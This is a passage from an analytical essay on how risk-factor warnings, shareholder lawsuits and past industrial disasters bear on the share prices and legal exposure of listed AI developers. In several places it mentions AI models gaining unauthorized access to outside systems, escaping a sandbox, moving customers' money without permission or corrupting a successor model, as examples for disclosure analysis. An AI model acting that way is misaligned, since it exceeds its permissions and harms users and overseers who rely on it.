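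Even then, researchers will have trouble measuring the reaction. If an update about dangerous capabilities lowers a developer's share price by 0.43%, as in Filzen's study, and the abnormal return on a single filing is typically off by 3 percentage points, researchers would need nearly 200 updates to distinguish the effect from noise. Five listed developers would take 13 years to issue that many, even if each included an update in all three of its quarterly reports every year. Researchers could detect a much larger effect without a large sample. If a warning convinced investors that the yearly chance of ruin was 1% instead of zero, the invented developer would lose a fifth of its value, about 30 times the effect that Campbell and colleagues found.

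AI warnings from ordinary companies would provide a larger sample. The studies by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues and by Jaworski and Sutton did not measure how share prices responded to these warnings, and that response would be hard to isolate. In the US, the warnings spread fastest between 2022 and 2024, during a boom in AI shares. Many companies that added a warning in those years were probably also starting to use or sell AI. If their shares rose, investors may have been responding to the new business and not to the warning.

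The method that Florackis and colleagues developed for cyberattacks could avoid some of these difficulties, because it scores a warning by its similarity to the warnings of companies that hackers had attacked, rather than by its length. Applying it in the same way to AI would require warnings from developers that had caused catastrophes, and no developer has yet caused one. Researchers could use near misses instead, such as the four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. But those cases are known because Anthropic disclosed them, so a score based on them might identify the most candid developers rather than the most dangerous.

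## Studies of disclosure and lawsuits

Even a warning that tells investors nothing new could raise a company's value by reducing what it expects to lose in shareholder lawsuits. This saving is hard to measure because companies that expect lawsuits disclose more, so a simple comparison of companies can make disclosure look harmful.

Suppose 200 companies are about to report disappointing earnings. Half have a severe shortfall and a 20% chance of a lawsuit if they say nothing beforehand. The other half have a mild shortfall and a 2% chance. An early warning halves the chance of a lawsuit in both groups. If 80 of the companies with severe shortfalls and 20 of those with mild ones warn shareholders, shareholders will sue about 8.2% of the companies that warned them and 5.6% of those that didn't. A researcher who compared these figures would wrongly conclude that warnings provoke lawsuits.

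Field, Lowry and Shu (2005), in *Does disclosure deter or trigger litigation?*, argued that this bias could explain why some earlier studies had found that disclosing bad news early triggers lawsuits. They estimated two equations together, one for how lawsuit risk affects disclosure and one for how disclosure affects lawsuit risk. To separate the two effects, researchers using this method need a factor that influences either disclosure or lawsuit risk without directly influencing the other. For example, a long habit of giving forecasts might make a company more likely to warn investors without giving them a reason to sue.

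Field and colleagues found no evidence that disclosure triggers lawsuits, and some evidence that it deters certain types. Such results depend on an often debatable assumption used to separate the two effects. For instance, a company that regularly issues forecasts also gives shareholders more statements to attack.

Later evidence is mixed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) reported that disclosure was followed by higher litigation costs once the 1995 act had created the safe harbor for forecasts. It suggested that the act may have discouraged companies from disclosing information, though it examined only one consequence of disclosure. The higher costs may arise because the act requires shareholders to identify each statement they consider misleading, and a company that says more gives them more statements to choose from.

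Field and colleagues studied early warnings of bad news that was about to come out anyway. A risk factor about an AI catastrophe describes something that may never happen, so the closest parallel to those warnings is a developer reporting a failed safety test before its customers hear about it.

### How legal changes affect what managers say

Researchers can also get around the bias by studying changes in the law, because companies do not choose when these happen. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) cites a 2001 study by Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, which found that US companies were significantly more likely to issue forecasts after the 1995 act. Other researchers found that an early earnings warning became less likely to lead to a lawsuit, and that judges dismissed more of the suits that challenged forward-looking statements. The safe harbor probably explains only part of the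 change, because the act also made shareholder suits harder to bring in general, and many managers had good news to forecast during the boom of the late 1990s.

Two later court decisions seemed to have the opposite effect. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit made securities suits harder to bring than they were elsewhere, and companies there issued fewer earnings forecasts. They issued more after the Supreme Court set a more uniform standard in 2007, according to a summary by the American Accounting Association. Weaker protection for shareholders thus reduced disclosure in this case, although the safe harbor had increased it while also weakening their position.

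The findings are compatible if fear of lawsuits makes managers release bad news early but hold back hopeful predictions. The existing safe harbor specifically protects predictions, so it encourages managers to make them, whereas a general obstacle to lawsuits removes a reason to admit bad news. SEC chairman Atkins has suggested a safe harbor for companies that do not disclose the effects of widely publicized events. This would be closer to a general obstacle, because it would protect companies that stay silent.

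### The 2005 rule and hopeful statements

Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, studied whether the SEC's rule requiring companies to disclose risk factors made managers more willing to discuss the future. They reasoned that the required warnings might also count as the "meaningful" cautions that the safe harbor requires, which could make it safer to publish optimistic forecasts.

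They compared "late disclosers", which had not disclosed risk factors before the rule, with companies that already had. The rule changed much less for the second group, so its behavior indicates what would have happened without the rule. Suppose that late disclosers went from 20 hopeful statements a year to 30, while the others went from 35 to 39. The estimated effect of the rule would be the difference between the two increases, or six statements. (These numbers are invented.)

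Late disclosers became more willing than other companies to make forward-looking statements in words, especially positive ones. The number of pessimistic statements changed little, according to Huang and Zang's university (HKUST 2022). The increase was larger at companies whose managers had more to gain from the safe harbor, including companies that shareholders had sued before. These managers had good reason to worry about such statements, since 57% of securities class actions filed from 2004 to 2018 alleged misleading forward-looking statements.

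This is indirect evidence that warnings reduce legal risk. Huang and colleagues saw that managers spoke more freely and inferred that the managers felt safer. They did not count lawsuits that the warnings prevented, and the managers could have been wrong. Managers may also have said more for other reasons. Writing a list of risks may force them to think harder about the future, which gives them more to say, and the SEC streamlined public offerings in the same set of reforms. But neither explains very well why the increase was mostly in positive statements, or why it was larger at companies with a history of lawsuits.

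Huang and colleagues also found that both the warnings and the additional positive statements made investors better informed. HKUST acknowledges that companies could treat the rule as a "license to lie" in their forecasts. Executives at a listed AI developer may feel more comfortable predicting rapid growth once they have described at length what could go wrong. If investors discount the warnings as legal text but believe the predictions, the shares could become overpriced.

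### What companies write when they fear lawsuits

Nelson and Pritchard studied how the threat of lawsuits affects the warnings companies give under the same rule. They estimated each company's risk of a securities fraud suit, then selected 181 companies that had ranked in the top decile of risk at least once and 112 that had never ranked above the sixth decile. They examined the companies' annual reports from 1996 to 2010.

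High-risk companies wrote far more about their risks than low-risk companies did. Their median risk discussion grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. The median at low-risk companies never exceeded 600 words while disclosure was voluntary. It rose sharply after the SEC made disclosure mandatory, but typically stayed below half the high-risk median.

To find out how much text companies copied from the year before, Nelson and Pritchard broke each year's warnings into every sequence of three consecutive words. They then calculated

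$$\text{Resemblance}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

where *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in two successive years. The top of the fraction counts the sequences that appear in both years, and the bottom counts those that appear in either. Identical texts score 1. The median was about 0.61 at high-risk companies and 0.77 at low-risk ones, compared with only about 0.01 for two unrelated companies. Even companies that feared lawsuits therefore reused most of their text.

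Suppose a developer writes "our model may escape its sandbox" one year and "our model did escape its sandbox" the next. The two versions share one of seven three-word sequences, so their similarity score is 0.14. In a 70,000-word risk section, the same change would barely alter the score, yet it could decide a lawsuit. An analyst who wants to know whether Anthropic's first annual report updates its prospectus would have to read the passages on weapons and loss of control, because a similarity score could miss the most important edits.

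Before 2005, the high-risk companies' warnings were also easier to read and more informative. When these companies wrote more than expected, their shares tended to be more volatile and more sensitive to the market over the next year. The low-risk companies' warnings had no such predictive value. After the rule, the two groups' warnings no longer showed a statistically significant difference in how well they predicted risk.

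While disclosure was voluntary, companies with the most to fear in court gave the most informative warnings, perhaps because judges had refused to accept cursory or outdated ones. This counts against the view that fear of lawsuits makes risk factors useless to investors. The high-risk companies were also larger and growing faster, but the results held with controls for size, growth and the style of the rest of the report.

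Fear of lawsuits helps explain why the lists keep growing. Companies added text when their litigation risk rose but did not remove it when the risk fell. Keeping an old warning has almost no downside, while deleting one could look like a mistake if the harm it described later happened.

### Which statements lead to lawsuits

Companies that use more optimistic language seem more likely to be sued by their shareholders. strategy+business, a management magazine, described a study that compared the earnings announcements of 165 companies sued by shareholders with those of 165 similar companies that were not. The sued companies used substantially more optimistic language. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's optimism score was associated with a 75.9% higher likelihood of a lawsuit.

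*When are Firms Sued for Qualitative Disclosures?* (Cazier, Merkley and Treu, 2020) found that a positive tone in forward-looking statements was significantly less related to later lawsuits than a positive tone in other statements. The safe harbor should have this effect, since it covers only forward-looking statements.

Robinson, Skinner and Wang (2023) studied conference calls at companies whose peers had been sued over environmental disclosures. After the lawsuits, these companies talked more about the future and less about what they had already done. If shareholders sued one AI developer over its account of a past safety test, rivals might likewise replace their own test results with plans. Each company would be acting sensibly on legal advice, but investors would lose the information they most need to judge whether a model is safe.

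### How judges and the SEC treat boilerplate

Congress and the SEC have told companies to avoid boilerplate. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, tested whether judges and SEC staff penalize it. In a 2018 version of the paper, they read court opinions on forward-looking statements and found 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which a judge had explicitly ruled on whether the company's warnings were good enough.

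Longer and vaguer warnings did better in court. The probability that a judge would find the warnings inadequate fell by 7.6% from the first to the third quartile of length, and by 13.7% with the same move toward less specific language. In their opinions, judges most often rejected warnings because the company had left out an important risk. This may explain the pattern, since a vague warning covers more possibilities than a precise one. One judge supported a ruling for Motorola partly by noting that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another approved warnings that were "virtually identical" to language the Ninth Circuit had already accepted.

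SEC staff seemed to favor companies whose wording resembled that of others in their industry. Among 33,725 annual observations of companies, those with similar wording were less likely to receive a letter criticizing their risk factors, although the difference was only about 0.5%. In a sample of 200 letters, staff asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one seven times.

These results do not prove that vague warnings help companies win lawsuits. The vague warnings may have been better in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, and 144 lawsuits is a small sample. The researchers' software also measured specificity by counting names, dates and amounts. A sentence explaining how a misaligned model could corrupt its successor contains none of these, so it would count as vague even though investors would learn a lot from it.

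Still, the study's findings are in tension with the research on share prices, which found that specific warnings were more useful to investors and analysts. A developer's lawyers may prefer a long list of broadly worded dangers, even though a few precise ones would serve its investors better. Anthropic's prospectus contains both, which adds to its length.

Shareholders seldom win by attacking the risk warnings themselves. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* quotes a New York federal court's 2024 remark, in the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds, that decisions upholding such fraud claims are "relatively uncommon". The court rejected the claims about SolarWinds's risk warnings but let the SEC pursue claims about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the case in 2025. An AI developer's published safety framework is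 more like that security statement than like a risk warning, so it may expose the company to more legal risk than its warnings do.

### Two ways to protect a share offering

Hanley and Hoberg (2012), in *Litigation risk, strategic disclosure and the underpricing of initial public offerings*, start from the fact that investors who sue over a prospectus need both a loss and a material omission. A company selling shares for the first time can therefore protect itself by disclosing more, which makes an omission less likely, or by setting a low offer price, which makes a loss less likely.

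In a 2011 version of the study, Hanley and Hoberg examined 1,623 US IPOs from 1997 to 2005. They could not observe omissions directly, so they looked for offerings in which the price changed a lot between the first filing and the sale while the text of the prospectus hardly changed. This pattern suggests that the company had learned something important from investors but had not disclosed it.

Companies that heavily revised the text of their prospectus were less likely to be sued than those that barely revised it. Lawsuits were most likely against companies that had raised their price without revising the text. Hanley and Hoberg think these companies learned good news and kept it from rivals. For example, an AI developer might discover at its roadshow that investors see an unexpected use for its model. If a competitor exploits that use first, shareholders can complain that the prospectus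 mentioned neither the opportunity nor the risk of losing it.

A low offer price did not reduce the total number of lawsuits. Shareholders sued over 165 of the offerings, about one in ten. Every suit included people who had bought shares later on the market, and a low offer price does not help them. But a low offer price did make a suit less likely to include claims under Section 11, the law on misleading registration statements. Banks benefit most from this, because 52 of the 55 suits that named them included such claims. A Section 11 suit over one offering cost the lead bank about $131 million of share-sale business in the following year.

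Careful companies may revise their prospectuses and also avoid trouble in other ways, so better disclosure may not have caused all of the reduction in lawsuits. The average first-day gain in the sample was also very high, at 38%, partly because the sample includes the internet bubble. However, *Litigation risk and IPO underpricing*, by Chen, Goyal and colleagues, provides further evidence that legal risk affects the offer price. Underpricing was greater at companies based in circuits with more liberal judges, and this effect was weaker where shareholders had to meet stricter standards to bring a case.

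Anthropic's 17% first-day gain gave its IPO buyers a cushion of this kind. If they paid $100 a share and the price rose to $117, it would have to fall by about 14.5% before they had a loss to claim under Section 11. Someone who bought at $117 and sold at $105 would have lost $12 a share but could claim nothing under that section, which measures losses from the offer price. The same test applies to SpaceX, so each company's liability for Section 11 damages depends on its later share price as well as its prospectus.

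These figures also suggest that ordinary lawsuits have little effect on the value of a very large developer. If Anthropic had the average 10% chance of being sued and would settle for $350 million, as Alphabet did over Google+, the expected cost would be $35 million. If thorough warnings halved that chance, they would save $17.5 million, or about 0.001% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion.

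The savings would be larger in a catastrophe. If the share price fell to half the offer price, IPO buyers would lose about $40 billion. If the chance of this were 1%, a warning that defeated all of their claims would have an expected value of about $400 million. That would justify a great deal of legal work, but it is less than 0.03% of the company's value, far too little to detect in the share price.

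### Lawsuits about AI

*Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta) counts 51 cases filed in the US from 2020 through 2025. A record 16 were filed in 2025, about 8% of all securities class actions that year. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) gives slightly different figures, with seven in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. The totals depend on what counts as an AI case. Shah and colleagues started from a Stanford database and removed seven suits that made no specific allegations about AI, including one against a company with "AI" in its name.

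They sorted the allegations into three groups, which overlap because some suits made more than one kind of claim:

| Allegation | Suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company exaggerated its AI | 33 | Apple allegedly advertised AI features without a working prototype |
| The company hid AI risks or limitations | 18 | The Trade Desk allegedly concealed problems with its AI advertising platform |
| An AI system failed | 6 | Evolv's AI security scanners allegedly missed some weapons |

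There is no category for catastrophe or misuse. The closest examples concern the physical safety of products such as Evolv's scanners and the self-driving cars of Tesla and General Motors. Shareholders usually sue after a share price falls, and no AI catastrophe has yet caused such a fall. The count therefore reflects what has gone wrong for investors so far, and is of little use in predicting how courts would treat a developer after a disaster.

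The Trade Desk case shows how shareholders argue that a company understated a risk. The company sells software for buying online advertisements. According to the complaint, it repeatedly promoted a new platform based on generative AI as a seamless upgrade that was winning over clients and speeding up growth. The shareholders say customers were actually having trouble switching to the platform and adoption was running late. They also allege that after these problems appeared, the company kept describing AI risks in generic terms, as things that might happen. The company then missed its revenue forecast, and its shares fell sharply.

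The shareholders argue that the optimistic statements were half-truths and that the warnings were too hypothetical. To win, they would also have to connect the fall in the share price to the concealed problems. The company could reply that the price fell because the company missed its forecast, and the shareholders would answer that the problems caused it to miss the forecast.

A suit over a dangerous model could follow the same pattern even without a catastrophe. Suppose a developer promotes a model as safe for banks and warns that models "may" behave unpredictably, but already knows that this one has moved customers' money without permission. If banks cancel their contracts and revenue falls short, shareholders who lose money can point to a warning that presented a known problem as hypothetical, and to internal reports that may show what executives knew. Most near misses would not lead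 to such a suit because they do not affect revenue.

Companies can also face claims over other companies' AI. Shareholders allege that Reddit failed to disclose how badly Google's AI-written search summaries were reducing visits to its website. According to Bloomberg Government, they say Reddit knew that users were reading the summaries without clicking through, and that it could not quickly fix the problem. By the same reasoning, a software company that depends on a frontier model might have to warn investors if it learned that a government was about to restrict that model.

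Defendants have done fairly well so far. Shah and colleagues report that judges dismissed at least some of the claims in all nine rulings on motions to dismiss between 2023 and mid-2025. But judges often allowed shareholders to revise their complaints, and some claims went ahead in cases such as Upstart's. The median of eight settlements was about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally. With so few settlements, the median could easily change as more cases end. The largest, a $189 million settlement by the self-driving truck company TuSimple, made up more than 70% of the total.

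Warnings to investors helped Tesla in December 2025, when the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims that the company had exaggerated its self-driving technology. Tesla had said that the technology was "highly complex" and constantly changing. The court thought these warnings made it less likely that Tesla had intended to deceive investors when it missed its target dates. An AI developer that missed a deadline for new safeguards could make a similar argument.

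In August 2025 a California federal court dismissed a suit against GitLab, which uses AI in its software development tools, partly because the company had introduced many of its claims with phrases like "we believe". Three former employees said its AI fell short but could not name a feature that had failed or explain how. Shareholders of a frontier developer might find it easier to point to specific failures, because published safety tests describe them in detail.

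### Arbitration

Companies can also try to keep shareholders out of court by requiring them to arbitrate federal securities claims. In September 2025 the SEC announced that such a requirement would not affect its decision on when a company's registration statement could take effect. The SEC had previously discouraged these requirements, and the investment firm Carlyle dropped one from its planned IPO in 2012 after the agency objected.

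State law may still prevent companies from requiring arbitration of these claims. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, amended its corporate law in 2025, and lawyers generally read the amendment as ruling out such requirements. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, does not appear to have an equivalent restriction.

Mandatory arbitration would affect small investors most. Someone who has lost $2,000 will rarely pay a lawyer to recover it, but thousands of such investors can share the cost of a class action. If a company's rules required each of them to arbitrate separately, most would give up. Large pension funds could still afford to bring claims, but arbitration is usually private, so other investors might never see the evidence.

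A company protected in this way would have less reason to write careful warnings. In Nelson and Pritchard's study, companies at low risk of shareholder lawsuits wrote short, repetitive warnings until the SEC required more. If AI developers could force shareholders into arbitration and the SEC also relaxed its rules on risk factors, both of the main legal pressures to disclose danger would weaken.

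## Evidence from industrial disasters

No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so the closest evidence on whether disclosing a hazard beforehand limits the fall in a company's share price comes from accidents involving chemical plants, oil rigs, nuclear reactors and aircraft. Researchers have mostly studied the rivals of the company that had the accident, because one company is too small a sample. A disaster makes investors reassess every company with a similar hazard. If shares fall less at companies that had already disclosed the hazard, the disclosure may have reduced their losses.

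### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 a toxic gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 4,000 people and injured 200,000. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) reports that Union Carbide's shares lost almost 26% in five trading days, after allowing for market movements. The shares fell further, partly recovered, and were still down about 26% a month after the leak.

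Rivals' shares lost far less over the same five days. Chemical companies that used compounds related to the gas fell 1.9%, and other chemical companies fell 1.2%. Both groups recovered their losses within about a month. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the initial falls included an extra discount for uncertainty, which shrank as the facts came out.

Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, tested whether earlier disclosure affected the rivals' losses. They measured abnormal returns over five days and scored what each company had written in its last financial report about environmental regulation, compliance, past and future spending, and lawsuits. Losses were larger for companies with more of their business in chemicals and smaller for those with fuller disclosure.

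The result on disclosure is fragile. It held when the researchers controlled for company size using revenue, but not when they used the logarithm of revenue, which stops a few giant companies from dominating the estimate. Average losses were also so small that fuller disclosure was probably worth a few percentage points at most. The recovery suggests this advantage may have lasted only weeks.

### Oil companies after Deepwater Horizon

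On April 20, 2010, a well BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers and sank the Deepwater Horizon rig, and the well spilled over four million barrels of oil, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2012). In *The BP Oil Spill*, Heflin and Wallace (2017) repeated the Bhopal test on other oil and gas companies.

In an earlier version of the study, Heflin and Wallace followed 162 companies for eight trading days and adjusted their returns for the oil price as well as the market. The group as a whole had no clear loss, but the 29 companies with deepwater operations in US waters lost 5.7% on average. Because all 29 received the same news on the same days, the researchers also ran the calculation on 39 other eight-day periods, and none produced as strong a result as the spill period.

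The researchers gave each company one point for each of seven subjects it covered in its last annual report or on its website, including a disaster plan, environmental liabilities and lawsuits. Among the 29 offshore companies, those that scored at or below the median of the whole sample lost about 8.2%, while those above it lost about 1.5%. The gap was between 4.8 and 6.9 percentage points after controlling for revenue. It was less reliable when the researchers measured company size by the logarithm of total assets, and 29 companies is a small sample.

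By the end of July, the average loss at the offshore companies was only 0.9%. They may have recovered, as the chemical companies did, but the margin of error over such a long period was several times larger than the estimate. If they did recover, the benefit of fuller disclosure went mainly to shareholders who sold in the first weeks.

Disclosures of problems such as liabilities and lawsuits counted toward the score, and excluding them generally weakened the result. Heflin and Wallace think investors saw a company's willingness to report such problems as a sign that it was ready for future accidents and regulation. By this reasoning, Anthropic's account of its models' unauthorized access to outside systems could reassure investors after an accident at a rival, even though the account describes failures.

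### Nuclear utilities after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and its reactors melted down. Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer found in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy* (2012) that Japanese nuclear utilities lost 9.9% in a week, or 3.0% excluding the plant's owner, TEPCO. French and German nuclear utilities lost about 6%, though these results were only weakly significant, and American ones had no statistically significant loss.

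National policy probably explains much of the difference. Shares in German utilities fell 3.3% on the day the government announced it would shut the country's oldest reactors, while those of utilities elsewhere in Europe did not move significantly, according to research that Beelitz, Cho and colleagues (2021) review in *Measuring CSR Disclosure when Assessing Stock Market Effects*. American utilities did lose value after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, especially those that relied most on nuclear power. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) note that tighter safety rules and canceled plants followed, in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*.

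Beelitz and colleagues studied 52 nuclear utilities in 16 countries, excluding TEPCO. The utilities lost 2.2% on average in three days. To measure disclosure, the researchers used a Bloomberg score, from 0 to 100, for how much environmental information each company had published. Without controls, the score had no significant relationship with losses, because Japanese companies and large companies tended to disclose more and also lost more. Once the researchers controlled for country, size and reliance on nuclear power, companies that disclosed more tended to lose less. Merely publishing a separate report on social responsibility made no significant difference.

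### Did disclosure help?

A company that is well prepared for accidents has more to disclose, such as a disaster plan. When an accident elsewhere makes regulation likely, its shares should fall less because compliance will cost it less, whether or not investors have read the plan. Disclosure would then indicate preparation but have no effect of its own on the share price.

Disclosure could also help investors tell prepared companies from unprepared ones. Without it, they might sell shares in both in the first days after a disaster and correct the mistake later. This benefit depends on the disclosure being true. A careless company that copied a careful one's wording might gain for a while, until investors learned how it really operated.

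None of these studies can separate the two explanations, because none compares equally prepared companies that differ only in what they wrote. A separate report made no difference after Fukushima, which counts against the idea that publishing anything at all is enough. The studies are also not fully independent, since Dennis Patten co-wrote both the Bhopal and the Fukushima papers.

*Environmental Disclosure and the Cost of Capital* (Bonetti, Cho and Michelon, 2023) covers 392 Japanese companies in many industries, not only energy. The Fukushima disaster raised their cost of capital by about two percentage points on average, but the increase was 1.2 points smaller at companies that had already published their carbon emissions. The researchers think the emissions figures helped investors judge how badly an electricity shortage would hurt each company, but warn that companies choose whether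 to disclose, so other differences between them could explain the result.

The size of the effect supports their caution. If the required return for the hypothetical $1 trillion developer rose from 9% to 9.8% instead of to 11%, the developer would be worth about $167 billion more. Emissions data alone can hardly be worth that much. More likely, the companies that published it were also better managed or less exposed to the shortage.

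After the BP spill, oil companies wrote more about their disaster plans, and Heflin and Wallace found that those with poor environmental records were the most likely to do this. The environmental performance of those companies later improved, so the added disclosure may not have been only for show. An AI developer that starts describing its safeguards only after a rival's accident may likewise be sincere, though investors would be right to wait for evidence.

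Evidence on companies that caused the trouble themselves is less consistent. Beelitz and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Christensen, which found that companies lost less value if they had published social responsibility reports. Its 749 observations were mostly lawsuits over bribery, discrimination and similar misconduct. A study of 1,531 cases in Taiwan found no such benefit overall, but did find one for first offenses and environmental cases. Langevoort cites research with an unfavorable implication for Anthropic. A good reputation reduced the loss in a company's value after a crisis, but being well known increased the loss and weakened the protection from a good reputation.

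### What BP had told investors

Investors sued BP in May 2010. Many of their complaints went back to 2005, when an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel then recommended safety reforms, and BP repeatedly told investors about its progress in making them.

In February 2012 Judge Keith Ellison allowed many claims by buyers of BP's New York-traded shares to proceed but dismissed all claims by US investors who had bought in London, according to The D&O Diary's *BP Deepwater Horizon Securities Suit, Though Narrowed, Survives Dismissal Motion* (2012). Claims based on twelve statements survived, according to a later opinion in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*. Some of the statements concerned BP's progress on the panel's recommendations, and others concerned its safety management system, which BP had described as covering its operations although it did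 not cover contractor-owned rigs such as Deepwater Horizon.

Investors could check these statements against the panel's list and the system's actual scope. Anadarko, another oil and gas company, had made vaguer statements about the safety of its gas wells. In 2018 a judge in the same Texas district dismissed a suit over those statements, treating all but one as opinion or "corporate cheerleading", according to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities Class Action*. An AI developer's safety framework is closer to BP's statements than to Anadarko's. If the framework appears to cover every copy of a model but leaves out those on a partner's servers, investors could make the same complaint.

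Investors' claims against BP survived dismissal, but most of the investors were not paid. Those who had bought shares before the explosion sought to recover the fall in the share price as a group, arguing that BP had hidden a risk that then came true. Judge Ellison refused to allow this in 2014, and the Fifth Circuit agreed in 2015. Some of these investors might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk, so the court could not award all of them the full fall in price.

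Investors' losses after an accident can be much larger than the part caused by concealment. Suppose investors think the hypothetical developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of ruin, while its own tests indicate 1%. They value it at $889 billion when it is worth $800 billion, so about 10% of the price they pay is excess. If an accident then halves the share price, the concealment explains only a fifth of their loss. Investors in an IPO are better placed, because Section 11 requires the company to prove which part of their loss had other causes.

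BP did pay investors for statements it made after the explosion. It had said the well was leaking up to 5,000 barrels a day, while its own data indicated a much higher rate. Government scientists later put the flow at more than 50,000 barrels a day. In 2012 BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle SEC charges over these statements. In 2016 it agreed to pay $175 million to people who had bought shares in the weeks after the explosion. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse dates the final judgment in the shareholders' case to February 2017.

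### Boeing's assurances about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. As with BP, the SEC's case concerned what Boeing said after the disaster had begun.

After the first crash, Boeing said in a press release that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal safety review had already found that MCAS posed an ongoing safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. After the second crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said there had been no gaps in how MCAS was certified, although Boeing had by then found documents suggesting otherwise. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings. That year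 a federal judge in Illinois also let part of a shareholder class action proceed.

In a separate Delaware suit, shareholders accused Boeing's directors of failing to oversee safety. A judge let the case proceed in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for safety. The directors' insurers then paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle. Anthropic is also a Delaware company, so its directors could face this kind of claim if they ignored warnings about a dangerous model, even if its prospectus had fully disclosed the danger.

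The SEC has also based charges partly on safety documents that were not written mainly for shareholders. In January 2019, a little over three years after the Fundão disaster, a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed in Brazil and killed 270 people. The SEC charged Vale with misleading investors about the dam's safety, partly in its sustainability reports, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023.

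### Who paid, and how much

| | Deepwater Horizon | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 11 | 346 |
| Fall in market value | About $105 billion by late June 2010 | About $27 billion in two days after the second crash |
| SEC penalty on the company | $525 million | $200 million |
| Shareholder settlement | $175 million | $237.5 million, paid to Boeing itself |
| Main payments for harm to others | $20.8 billion to federal, state and local governments | $500 million fund for families, $1.77 billion for airlines |

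BP's SEC penalty and its settlement with investors together came to about 0.7% of the fall in its market value. Boeing's SEC penalty was also about 0.7% of the two-day fall in its market value. Most of each fall reflected the expected cost of the disaster rather than any deception, so these low figures do not prove that investors got too little. BP eventually put the total cost of the spill at about $65 billion before tax, which was less than the fall in its market value at the lowest point.

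The payments also show that a company's costs are only loosely related to the harm it does. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million, or about $2,300 for each person killed or injured. Boeing's fund came to about $1.4 million for each death, although families could also sue or settle separately. BP's accident killed far fewer people but cost the company far more, because it damaged the coast and livelihoods of a rich country with strict pollution laws. The cost of an AI disaster to shareholders would likewise depend on where the victims lived and what they could prove.

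Langevoort notes the objection that shareholders who sue after a disaster may have stood to profit from the risk, while the other victims were only exposed to the harm. The company usually pays the settlement, so the money comes from its current shareholders. Those who bought before the deception began lose money from both the disaster and the settlement.

### How far AI resembles these industries

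In all three industries, investors singled out the companies whose hazards most resembled the one that had just caused harm. After an AI disaster, shares in other frontier developers would therefore probably fall most, and shares in companies that merely use AI would fall much less. The oil study suggests that Anthropic's fuller warnings would soften its fall compared with SpaceX's, but Anthropic is also more exposed because it depends entirely on AI, whereas SpaceX has rockets and satellites. The study estimated effects of similar size for exposure and disclosure, so it does not indicate which company would lose more.

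Rivals can also gain from a disaster. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, other American oil companies' shares rose because the threat to supply pushed up oil prices. If regulators shut down one AI developer's models after an accident and left the others running, its customers would need a replacement. Ferstl and colleagues report that German solar companies' shares rose more than 50% in the week after Fukushima, but an AI model has no equally obvious substitute outside the industry.

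New regulation is the other clear parallel. After the BP spill, the US government suspended work on 33 deepwater wells and stopped issuing new permits for months, and the White House supported removing a $75 million cap on liability for spills. Shares in Japan's other nuclear utilities fell on news that the utilities might have to help pay for TEPCO's accident. A government could similarly halt the training of new models or make every frontier developer contribute to a compensation fund, and investors in careful developers would then lose money because of a careless one.

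The size of the losses is much harder to apply to AI. Chemists knew that the Bhopal gas was poisonous, and engineers knew that wells could blow out, so investors had to revise the odds of a familiar kind of accident. An AI disaster might reveal an ability or a kind of failure that nobody had looked for, and investors would not know which other models shared it. Drillers and their insurers also had decades of accidents to estimate costs from. AI has had only near misses, so the first disaster could move rivals' share prices much more than Bhopal or Deepwater Horizon did.

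Investors in the older industries could also look up part of what an accident would cost. The oil company Venoco, which Heflin and Wallace quote, told investors it had up to $50 million of insurance for controlling a damaged offshore well and related costs, and $250 million for third-party claims. American nuclear operators must all contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more than that reactor's insurance covers. AI developers have no such arrangement, so after a disaster investors would have to estimate each company's share of the costs while lawmakers were still deciding it.

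## How markets have priced the risks of AI companies

The share prices of AI companies may reflect how much investors worry about an AI disaster, though there is no published figure for what one would cost a developer's shareholders. Researchers have looked for signs of this worry in the returns on thousands of US shares. The offerings of SpaceX and Anthropic also put prices on two companies that build frontier models.

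### News about AI risk and share returns

As with cyber risk, if investors dislike AI risk, the shares most exposed to it should earn more on average. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested this with ten years of articles from *The Wall Street Journal*. The method had five steps:

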